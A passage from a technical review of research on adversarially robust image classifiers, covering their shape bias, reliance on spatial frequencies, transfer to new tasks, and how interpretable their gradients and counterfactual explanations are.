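In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) gave this test to three standard convolutional networks and to robust versions of them trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The standard versions had a shape bias of 22% to 26%, and the robust ones 65% to 70%. Each network's answer matched one of the two cues on only 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images, so the scores leave out at least a quarter of the answers.

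Tests without conflicting cues gave similar results. Chen and colleagues started with photographs that both the standard and the robust ResNet-50 classified correctly, then removed one cue at a time. When they destroyed the overall shape by cutting the photographs into squares and shuffling them, the standard network got 58% right and the robust one 34%. When they reduced the objects to silhouettes, the standard network got 4% right and the robust one 22%.

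Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones, and a less accurate network might use different cues for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled for this by undertraining a standard network so that its accuracy was close to that of the robust networks. They tested the networks on photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, repainted in the style of random paintings. The fully trained standard network got 7.3% right, the undertrained one got 7.2%, and a robust one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 got 18.8%. On another collection, Caltech-256, the robust network's lead over the fully trained standard one was only three percentage points.

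The change did not require much robustness. Networks trained against perturbations of up to 1/255 did about as well on the repainted photographs as those trained against 8/255, although the more weakly trained networks failed on more than 98% of images under an attack of 8/255. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that weak adversarial training was enough to make gradients look meaningful.

### Other norms and architectures

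*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the comparison to both common norms, three sizes of convolutional network and a family of transformers called XCiT. The table gives some of its results for an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It shows the share of all answers that matched the shape in images with conflicting cues. People score 78% on this measure rather than 96% because some of their answers match neither cue.

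| Viewer | Shape answers on conflicting cues | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Altered contrast | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.4% | 23.8% | 48.1% | 83.6% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50, robust (ℓ2) | 44.0% | 25.6% | 60.6% | 32.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, robust (ℓ∞) | 43.1% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 25.6% | 37.5% | 61.9% | 98.9% | 69.8% |
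| XCiT-S12, robust (ℓ∞) | 46.8% | 31.9% | 63.8% | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| People | 77.6% | 87.1% | 75.3% | 66.1% | 46.4% |

Shape answers rose by a similar amount under both norms, and they rose in both the convolutional networks and the transformer. The evidence for transformers is more limited because only the smallest one had a standard version for comparison.

In other results, adversarial training made the networks less like people. The standard ResNet-50 was better than people at recognising images with altered contrast, and the robust versions were much worse. Edge drawings are the most informative test, because they contain almost nothing but shape. People recognised 87% of them. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's score by two percentage points, to 26%, and lowered the transformer's.

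### Why small attacks make fine detail unreliable

Gavrikov and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain the rise in shape answers. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. A wave can repeat at most 112 times across an image 224 pixels wide.

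In natural photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under the ℓ2 norm, changes of equal strength count equally at any frequency. Suppose a wave with 4 cycles per image has a strength of 40, and one with 80 cycles has a strength of 2. An attacker limited to a change of 3 can weaken the coarse wave only from 40 to 37, but can turn the fine wave from 2 to −1, which swaps its light and dark stripes. This misleads a network that relies on the fine wave, so adversarial training teaches it to rely on the coarse one. The same reasoning applies to the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, where robust training reduced the weight of directions with little variance.

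Texture is mostly fine detail, while an object's outline remains visible without it. A network that relies less on fine detail should therefore choose shape more often when shape and texture conflict. Gavrikov and colleagues add that cue-conflict images have much the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, whereas images with altered contrast or added noise do not. This may be why adversarial training improves performance on cue-conflict images and worsens it on the others. They acknowledge that this does not explain every result. On repainted photographs, for example, adversarial training helped the convolutional networks but made the transformer worse.

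Zhang and Zhu tested the use of frequencies more directly by filtering photographs that each network had classified correctly. When only the low frequencies remained, a robust network still got 71.1% right, compared with 15.8% for a standard one. When only the high frequencies remained, the robust network got 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. But in tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, which used different filters and counted all images, adversarial training barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on blurred photographs, which stayed at about 40%, compared with 56% for people. Robust networks clearly depend less on fine detail, but they do not always make better use of coarse detail.

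### The frequencies people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that people rely on a narrow band of middle frequencies, so this shift toward the lowest frequencies may not bring networks closer to them. They used critical band masking, a method that originated in hearing research, to add noise to one range of frequencies at a time and measure how much a viewer can tolerate. If a little noise ruins recognition, the viewer must be sensitive to that range.

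Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. The noise came in seven bands, each one octave wide, which means that the highest frequency in the band is twice the lowest. For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and called it the viewer's channel. Its width in octaves is

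$$w = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve. The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and covered roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found a similar channel for recognising letters and striped patterns.

Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as about two to four times as wide as the human one. The narrowest, in a vision transformer, was 2.3 octaves wide, so its upper limit was about five times its lower one. The widest, in a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, was 5.98 octaves wide, a ratio of more than 60. In a series of ResNet-50s with budgets from 0 to 5, stronger adversarial training generally widened the channel and moved it further from the human one.

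Across all 76 networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias, and people had the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias. Among the adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and those with wider channels were more robust. Adversarial training therefore raises shape bias while widening the channel, although across all the networks wider channels go with less shape bias. This counts against the idea that robust networks prefer shape for the same reason as people.

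The 66% figure is less impressive than it seems because the series contained only ten networks, and three random predictors would explain about a third of the variation among them by chance. The widening may also be partly a side effect of the low-contrast photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues found that robust networks perform poorly when contrast is altered, and a network that already has trouble recognising an image may fail when a little noise is added at almost any frequency. Its channel would then look wide even if it used a narrow range of frequencies to recognise clear photographs.

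Noise masking and filtering also measure different things. A network may depend on low frequencies and still make errors when noise is added at high ones. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results even in people, and that their own findings are compatible with earlier evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies. Robust networks may therefore resemble people in relying less on the finest detail but differ from them in how much noise they can tolerate.

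### Changing frequency reliance without adversarial training

A preference for certain frequencies could be a cause of robustness or a by-product of it. Zhenan Shao and colleagues tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026). They began with ResNet-18 networks, each trained both to classify 50 ImageNet categories and to match fMRI recordings from one region of the human visual pathway. Such "neurally guided" networks are more robust than ordinary ones, especially when the recordings come from later regions.

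To see which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers attacked it using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured the frequencies in the successful perturbations. This works because an attacker with a limited budget will concentrate on whatever the network is most sensitive to. Across seven guided networks and three controls, robustness correlated almost perfectly with reliance on the human channel (ρ = 0.98). It also rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (ρ = 0.87) and fell with reliance on the finest detail (ρ = −0.81).

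Shao and colleagues then trained new networks, without brain recordings, to rely on particular frequencies. In 30% to 80% of the training images, depending on the condition, they left one frequency band intact and scrambled the positions of the waves outside it. This destroys edges and outlines at the scrambled frequencies but keeps the strength of every wave. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them with PGD, using perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

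| Frequencies left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies and part of the human channel | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either the human channel or below 3.5 cycles, varying by image | Lower |

The training shifted the networks towards the intended frequencies. The shift was much larger in the low-frequency networks than in the neurally guided ones, but the low-frequency networks became only modestly more robust. The new networks' representations also did not become much more similar to one person's brain recordings. The near-perfect correlation with the human channel was therefore misleading, because relying on that channel did not make a network robust.

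In every condition Shao and colleagues tested, some of the training images still contained intact fine detail, so the networks could learn to use coarse detail without learning to ignore fine detail. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises networks on every image for responding to fine detail. The results show that a human-like preference for certain frequencies is not enough to produce robustness, but they do not rule out the frequency explanation of adversarial training's effects, because none of the networks were adversarially trained.

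### Preferring shape and recognising shape

The shape-bias score is a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. They also found that people often disagree about what the textures in these images show, which makes a preference for shape harder to interpret. But worse texture recognition cannot fully explain the higher shape bias of robust networks, because ResNet-50's shape answers rose from 17% to 44% of all images in Gavrikov and colleagues' experiment.

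In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks recognise how the parts of an object fit together. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same local detail, so a network can tell them apart only by the arrangement. It scores a point when it names both correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would achieve this about once in 81 pairs.

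Shape bias rose with the adversarial training budget, but the anagram score stayed flat. Training on repainted photographs had the same effect. But of two transformers with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained only on labelled images scored 24% on the anagrams, while the one trained on images with text scored 78%. The anagrams look like black paintings on a grey background, a style that robust networks may handle especially badly, but these networks barely improved on the edge drawings either.

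Several other methods raise shape bias. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images reduces texture bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks trained on images that imitate the development of human sight had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained network, which remained well below the human range. Very large models can also score highly. Wolff and colleagues gave OpenCLIP a human level of shape bias by blurring the test images, without retraining the model.

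Blurring an image removes fine detail that competes with shape, but it cannot teach a network anything about shape. Adversarial training seems to work partly in the same way, by making a network less responsive to fine detail. A higher shape bias therefore does make a network more like people in which cue it follows when two conflict, but it is weak evidence that the network recognises shapes as people do. People prefer shape and can also name an object from its outline alone, which robust networks mostly cannot do.

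## Whether robust features transfer better to new tasks

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task, usually ImageNet classification, for a new task with fewer labelled images. Engstrom and colleagues proposed that robust training gives a network features closer to the ones people use. If so, those features might also suit new tasks better, since people use what they know about familiar objects to learn about unfamiliar ones. Robust networks do often transfer better, but factors unrelated to human vision can explain much of their advantage.

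In fixed-feature transfer, researchers freeze the pretrained network, run the new images through it, and train a linear classifier on the representation just before the category scores. The classifier can use only what the representation contains, so its accuracy measures how useful that representation is for categories the network never learned. In full-network transfer, training on the new task starts from the pretrained parameters and updates all of them. This usually gives higher accuracy but reveals less about the original representation.

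Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, had reasons to expect robust networks to transfer either better or worse than standard ones. Earlier research had found that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, and robust networks have lower ImageNet accuracy. If robust networks transferred better anyway, their representations would have to contain something useful that ImageNet accuracy does not measure.

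### Twelve image collections

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, both normally and adversarially, using nine ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 5 for the adversarial training. They transferred these networks to 12 image datasets and compared the best standard network with the best robust one. To limit the effect of luck, they chose the budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

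The table gives the robust network's lead in percentage points. The middle column, calculated from the detailed results in the same paper, leaves out the widest architecture.

| Image collection | Fixed-feature | Fixed-feature, without the widest architecture | Full-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +21.1 | +20.5 | +3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.2 | +13.9 | +1.0 |
| Cars | +6.8 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Aircraft | +5.7 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
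| Food | +3.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | +2.8 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Birds | +2.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Caltech-256 | +2.3 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Flowers | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pets | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Textures | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

With fixed features, the robust networks were ahead on all 12 datasets, but by a wide margin only on the two CIFAR datasets. Training the full network shrank most of the leads, though eight were still statistically significant.

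Many of the robust models' smaller leads in fixed-feature transfer depend on the widest architecture, which is four times as wide as ResNet-50. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raised its accuracy from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.7% to 43.8% on aircraft. On the other three architectures, the same budget changed CIFAR-100 accuracy by about two points at most. Spread evenly over an image, a change of 0.01 alters each pixel value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Resistance to such changes is unlikely to explain a gain of 15 points in one architecture and almost none in the others. The standard version of the widest network may have transferred unusually badly.

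The same network also affects the paper's finding that extra width keeps improving transfer in robust networks but not in standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the three standard ResNet-50s scored 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% in order of increasing width, while those trained with a budget of 3 scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5%. The drop from 81.3% to 79.8% comes from the widest standard network, which did much better after almost imperceptible adversarial training.

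To separate the effects of accuracy and robustness, Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures with the budget fixed at 3. ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network accuracy on CIFAR-10 better for these models (R² = 0.97) than for their standard versions (R² = 0.79). They therefore suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness at the expense of accuracy. The net effect varied by dataset. DenseNet-161, the most accurate of the six, transferred better than its standard version to both CIFAR datasets but worse to the other five listed.

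They also used ResNet-50s as the starting point for systems that locate objects in a photograph or trace their outlines. On each of three benchmarks, the best robust starting point beat the standard one. But an older standard ResNet-50 that the software's settings had been tuned for did very slightly better on one of the two object-location benchmarks.

### The budget and the resolution of the images

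Salman and colleagues found that the best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better for the other datasets. Their ResNet-50 results show this difference between CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 37 pet breeds. For the last column, they shrank the pet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them again.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, fixed-feature | CIFAR-10, full-network | Pets, fixed-feature | Shrunken pets, fixed-feature |
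|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8% | 79.6% | 97.2% | 90.9% | 54.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 85.4% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 91.1% | 97.9% | 89.6% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 87.8% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 82.5% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 0 to 3 cut the fixed-feature error from 20.4% to 5.2%, even though ImageNet accuracy fell by 13 points. On the original pet photographs, the same increase almost doubled the error.

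Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between categories are. If two categories differ by less than the budget, a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size cannot separate them. CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide to fit ImageNet networks, which turns each pixel into a block of about 7 by 7. ℓ2 distances between images become about seven times larger, so larger budgets do less harm.

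The shrinking test supports this explanation. When the researchers shrank all 12 collections and then enlarged them again, the best robust ResNet-50 beat the standard one on every collection, by 3 to 22 points. They call resolution a crude stand-in for how fine the differences are and do not consider the test conclusive.

Enlarged thumbnails also lack fine detail, which standard networks depend on more than robust ones do. The large CIFAR gains may therefore come mainly from robust networks coping better with blurry images. Robust networks would then resemble people in tolerating blur, which is a much narrower similarity than recognising objects by the same features.

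### Small target datasets

Transfer matters most when labelled images are scarce. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) retrained only the last few layers of ResNet-50, using anywhere from 100 images to a full dataset. They repeated this with different random selections of images, retraining 14,400 networks in total. The table compares a standard network with one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

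| Target images used | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| 800 | 49.2% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| 3,200 | 74.3% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| 12,800 | 88.7% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

With 800 images of house numbers, the robust network did nearly as well as the standard network did with 3,200. The robust network's advantage was largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet, and almost disappeared when all the images were available. A network trained from scratch on the full set of house numbers did better than either, at 96.5%.

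Training on random noise also improved transfer, though less than adversarial training did. A one-step attack during training worked almost as well as a 20-step one.

Utrera and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to robust networks' preference for shape over texture. But all six of their target datasets consist of small images that they had to enlarge, so tolerance of missing detail could explain much of the benefit. Shape preference alone is not enough. Salman and colleagues found that, on every dataset they compared, robust networks transferred better than networks trained on repainted photographs, although such training can raise shape bias at least as much.

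The more direct argument for human-like learning in Utrera and colleagues' paper uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for a given test image:

$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{train})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{test})$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. After both networks were retrained on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image belonged to the same category as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. In their examples, a blue car influenced the robust network's prediction for another blue car, while the standard network's prediction depended most on a red truck. They compare this with the way people learn concepts from similar examples. However, no participants judged how similar the images were, and a shared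 category label is weak evidence that two images look alike to a person.

### When adversarial training helps in theory

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simple model that does not involve human perception. The model has many source tasks, each with two categories labelled y = +1 and −1. An image in task t is yμₜ plus random noise, where the signal μₜ differs between tasks. The signals are all combinations of the same few directions, which the network has to find so that it can reuse them for a new task.

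The network is linear. For each source task it learns weights β of length at most 1, using an estimate μ̂ₜ of the signal made from noisy images. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε, it solves

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2 \le 1} \; \big(-\beta \cdot \hat\mu_t + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_2\big)$$

If the estimated signal is shorter than ε, the best choice is β = 0 and the task contributes nothing; otherwise β points along the estimated signal, as in ordinary training. Suppose one task has a signal of length 1 and another a signal of length 10, and noise shifts each estimate sideways by 0.5. The first estimate is off by about 27 degrees and the second by about 3. Ordinary training gives both directions equal weight when it combines the tasks, whereas adversarial training with ε = 5 keeps only the more accurate one.

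In Deng and colleagues' analysis, adversarial training improves transfer only if the source tasks vary greatly in difficulty, the perturbation budget lies between the strengths of the weak and strong signals, and the easy tasks together cover all the shared directions. If all the tasks are equally hard, ordinary training is already close to the best possible, so adversarial training can improve transfer only slightly.

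Under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which removes every input value whose estimated signal is below ε. This helps if the number of values that carry the signal, s, is small enough that s² is much less than the total number of values, p. For an image with 150,528 values, s would have to be well below 388. Deng and colleagues note that natural images become sparse after suitable transformations, but ordinary adversarial training attacks the pixels themselves, so it is unclear how far the result applies to photographs.

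Their experiments suggest that adversarial training and extra data can each improve transfer. They trained ResNet-18 with the true labels for 10% of ImageNet, then added the remaining images with labels predicted by another network. Fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.0% to 78.8% with the extra images alone, to 82.8% with adversarial training alone, and to 87.8% with both.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, also explain better linear transfer without appealing to human vision. They link it to a reduction in Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive a representation is to changes in its input.

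### Whether robustness itself carries over

A robust network can transfer well to a new task and still produce a classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust on CIFAR-10 after full-network training. According to Utrera and colleagues, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had already shown that retraining more of a network's layers removes more of its robustness. The 2019 paper also found that standard networks transferred with higher ordinary accuracy than robust ones, so robust networks' advantage in transfer depends on the set-up, even for CIFAR.

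Freezing the pretrained network preserves more of its robustness than fine-tuning it. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of images, that a new classifier can inherit robustness from frozen features even if it trains only on unaltered images. There is good evidence that robust pretraining helps on tasks that require robustness. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) found it essential for robust object detectors. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers and added that the new linear layer should start out robust too.

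### Modern pretrained networks

The standard networks in the 2020 experiments were trained only on ImageNet. Researchers can now start from networks trained on far larger collections, including billions of images paired with text from the web. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, scoring each on unaltered images, three kinds of adversarial attack, and common distortions such as blur.

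Robustly pretrained models took the top three places when only a linear classifier was trained, and again when the whole network was trained for five passes through the data. After 50 passes, the best robustly pretrained model came ninth, and a standard ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, came first. The top total score after 50 passes was 53% higher than the top score with only a linear classifier trained.

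The advantage therefore holds mainly when there is little retraining. Every network in the benchmark also received adversarial training on the new task, so this finding does not directly update the 2020 results. All five robustly pretrained networks had learned from the smaller version of ImageNet, so the ninth place does not show that robust pretraining is inferior for a given amount of data.

Making a network robust after it has been pre-trained on web-scale data can worsen its performance on tasks it already does well. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that one method of adversarial training lowered CLIP's average accuracy on unaltered images by 13% across a range of datasets. The paper's own method, which uses the original CLIP to guide the training, avoided most of this loss.

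### Useful features and human-like features

Good transfer shows that a representation contains information useful for the new task, but people may ignore that information or be unable to see it. In Deng and colleagues' theory, adversarial training improves transfer by discarding noisy tasks or uninformative pixels, and it would do so equally well for data that no person could interpret.

The effect of the budget is also hard to reconcile with the idea that human-like features cause the improvement. A network with the architecture and budget that gave Engstrom and colleagues their recognisable inversions had a fixed-feature accuracy on the original pet photographs eight points below the standard network's. If features that look more meaningful to people generally transferred better to new tasks, the loss should not be so large on a task people can do by eye.

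A defender of the human-like view could reply that a budget of 3 is too large for pets because it removes details people use, such as coat markings. This is plausible and agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that no single pixel budget matches human sensitivity. But it also means the same robust training can make a network's features more human-like for blurry thumbnails and less so for sharp photographs of similar animals. Transfer accuracy cannot distinguish these cases without a separate comparison with people.

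## Whether interpretability tools work better on robust networks

People use interpretability tools to see how a network reaches its answers. Ilyas and colleagues argued that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Robust networks rely less on such patterns, so they should be easier to explain. But an explanation can look better without describing the network's computation more accurately, and even an accurate one may not help anyone predict the network's behaviour or find its mistakes. Appearance, faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests, and there are far fewer tests of usefulness than of the other two.

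### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel, and it looks much clearer for robust networks than for standard ones.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested whether the advantage extends to other kinds of map. They applied nine methods to 12 ImageNet networks, including standard and robust versions of five architectures, and checked whether the maps picked out the object that people had boxed. Robust networks did significantly better with the three methods based on input gradients. They did no better with methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, or with methods such as GradCAM that map the activity in a late layer. GradCAM located objects correctly 62% of the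 time on average, compared with 47% for plain gradients. Someone with a standard network can therefore get a good-looking map by switching methods, without changing the network.

Matching a human-drawn box is also a doubtful test of whether a map is faithful. If a network recognises horses partly by the blue sky behind them, a faithful map should highlight the sky, but it would fail this test for doing so.

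Two other common scores, Deletion and Insertion, don't need human-drawn boxes, but they depend on how confident the network is. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the network's confidence falls, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image and measures how fast confidence rises. Robust networks scored better on Deletion and standard networks on Insertion, largely because robust networks are less confident. The robust ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the standard one. If confidence fell in the same proportion at every step, the robust network's Deletion score would be 37% lower even if the two maps were identical. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence.

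### Whether gradients mark the pixels that matter

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used a four-step method called DiffROAR to test whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful for classification.

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that keeps only the bottom 10%. Set all other pixels to zero.
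3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive score means that large gradients mark useful pixels, and a random ranking would score zero on average. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-category version of ImageNet, standard ResNets scored below zero whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Robust ResNets scored above zero, and larger training budgets raised the score. Simple standard networks trained on house numbers also scored above zero.

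DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The positions of those pixels could themselves reveal the category. For example, if a robust network's largest gradients trace a bird's outline, the new network could recognise the bird from that outline, whatever the pixel values.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew in advance which pixels mattered. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has a handwritten 0 or 1 in a randomly chosen half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed their answers. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top half, the standard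 networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where useful features appear in other images. They proved that it can occur in a simplified problem where one of several positions holds the signal and the others hold only faint noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal standard classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal.

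They also trained networks on a version with five positions, one holding +1 or −1 and the rest zero. Without an attack, a classifier that added up the five values would always be right. But an attacker who could shift each value by 0.35 could turn a total of 1 into −0.75. A classifier that ignored values up to 0.35 would withstand this attack, because the true position would still hold at least 0.65. Its gradient would also be zero at the empty positions. The adversarially trained network's gradients singled out the true position. It is still not known how adversarial training reduces leakage in larger networks.

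In these cases, a standard network's gradient correctly shows that the score would change if someone began to draw a digit in the other half of the image. It misleads only people who read it as a list of the pixels that produced the current answer. That reading is much safer for robust networks, at least with plain gradients, which were the only kind of map in the main experiments.

### Training networks to have interpretable gradients

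If robustness makes gradients easier to interpret, training a network to have interpretable gradients might also make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), before Ganz and colleagues ran similar experiments. Both methods reward a network when its gradients point in the same direction as chosen targets. Noack and colleagues used saliency maps as the targets and also penalised large gradients. Most of the targets came from an adversarially trained network and were averaged over 50 noisy copies of each image to smooth them. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack.

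| Training method | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 budget 80/255 | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Small gradients only | 85.4% | 59.0% | 32.3% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 28.0% |
| Targets from a robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.7% | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 90.3% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

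Much of the robustness came from keeping gradients small, since even shuffled targets raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 0.7% to 29.2%. The content of the targets also mattered. Unshuffled targets added another 17 points, and on MNIST, shuffling more pixels made the network less robust even though it also made the gradients smaller.

But the useful targets came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied some of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that the smoothed maps, which they consider easier to interpret, usually worked better than the same network's raw gradients. No participants rated either kind of map, so the experiment links robustness more clearly to a robust network's gradients than to maps people find easier to understand.

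### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define it as the image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original that makes the network most confident in a target category. Finding that image is the same calculation as a targeted attack, so on a standard network the changes look like noise. A counterfactual made by changing pixels directly therefore requires a robust network, unless something else, such as an image generator, restricts the changes.

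Adversarial training alone can leave a network confident about images that contain nothing recognisable. Augustin and colleagues therefore also trained networks to stay unsure about unrelated images, even under attack. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on unrelated images to 34%, from 56% with ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 stayed at about 70%, and accuracy without an attack rose from 90.8% to 93.5%.

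In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues found that measuring changes to an image with the ℓ2 norm spreads them into the background, while using the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, concentrates them in a few unnaturally coloured pixels. They used ℓ1.5, a norm between the two. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 94 sets of images and found the ℓ1.5 versions realistic 38% of the time, compared with 34% for ℓ2 and 24% for ℓ1. All the images came from one robust network, so the ratings do not compare robust networks with standard ones.

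The counterfactuals also exposed mistakes the researchers had not been looking for. When they changed images towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, marks resembling text kept appearing. Of the 1,300 training photographs for that category, 90 had watermarks, 53 of them from the same stock-photo company. The researchers then added that company's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images classified as "Granny Smith" that showed one.

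| Network | Precision, original images | Precision, with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Noisy Student | 90.3% | 68.3% |

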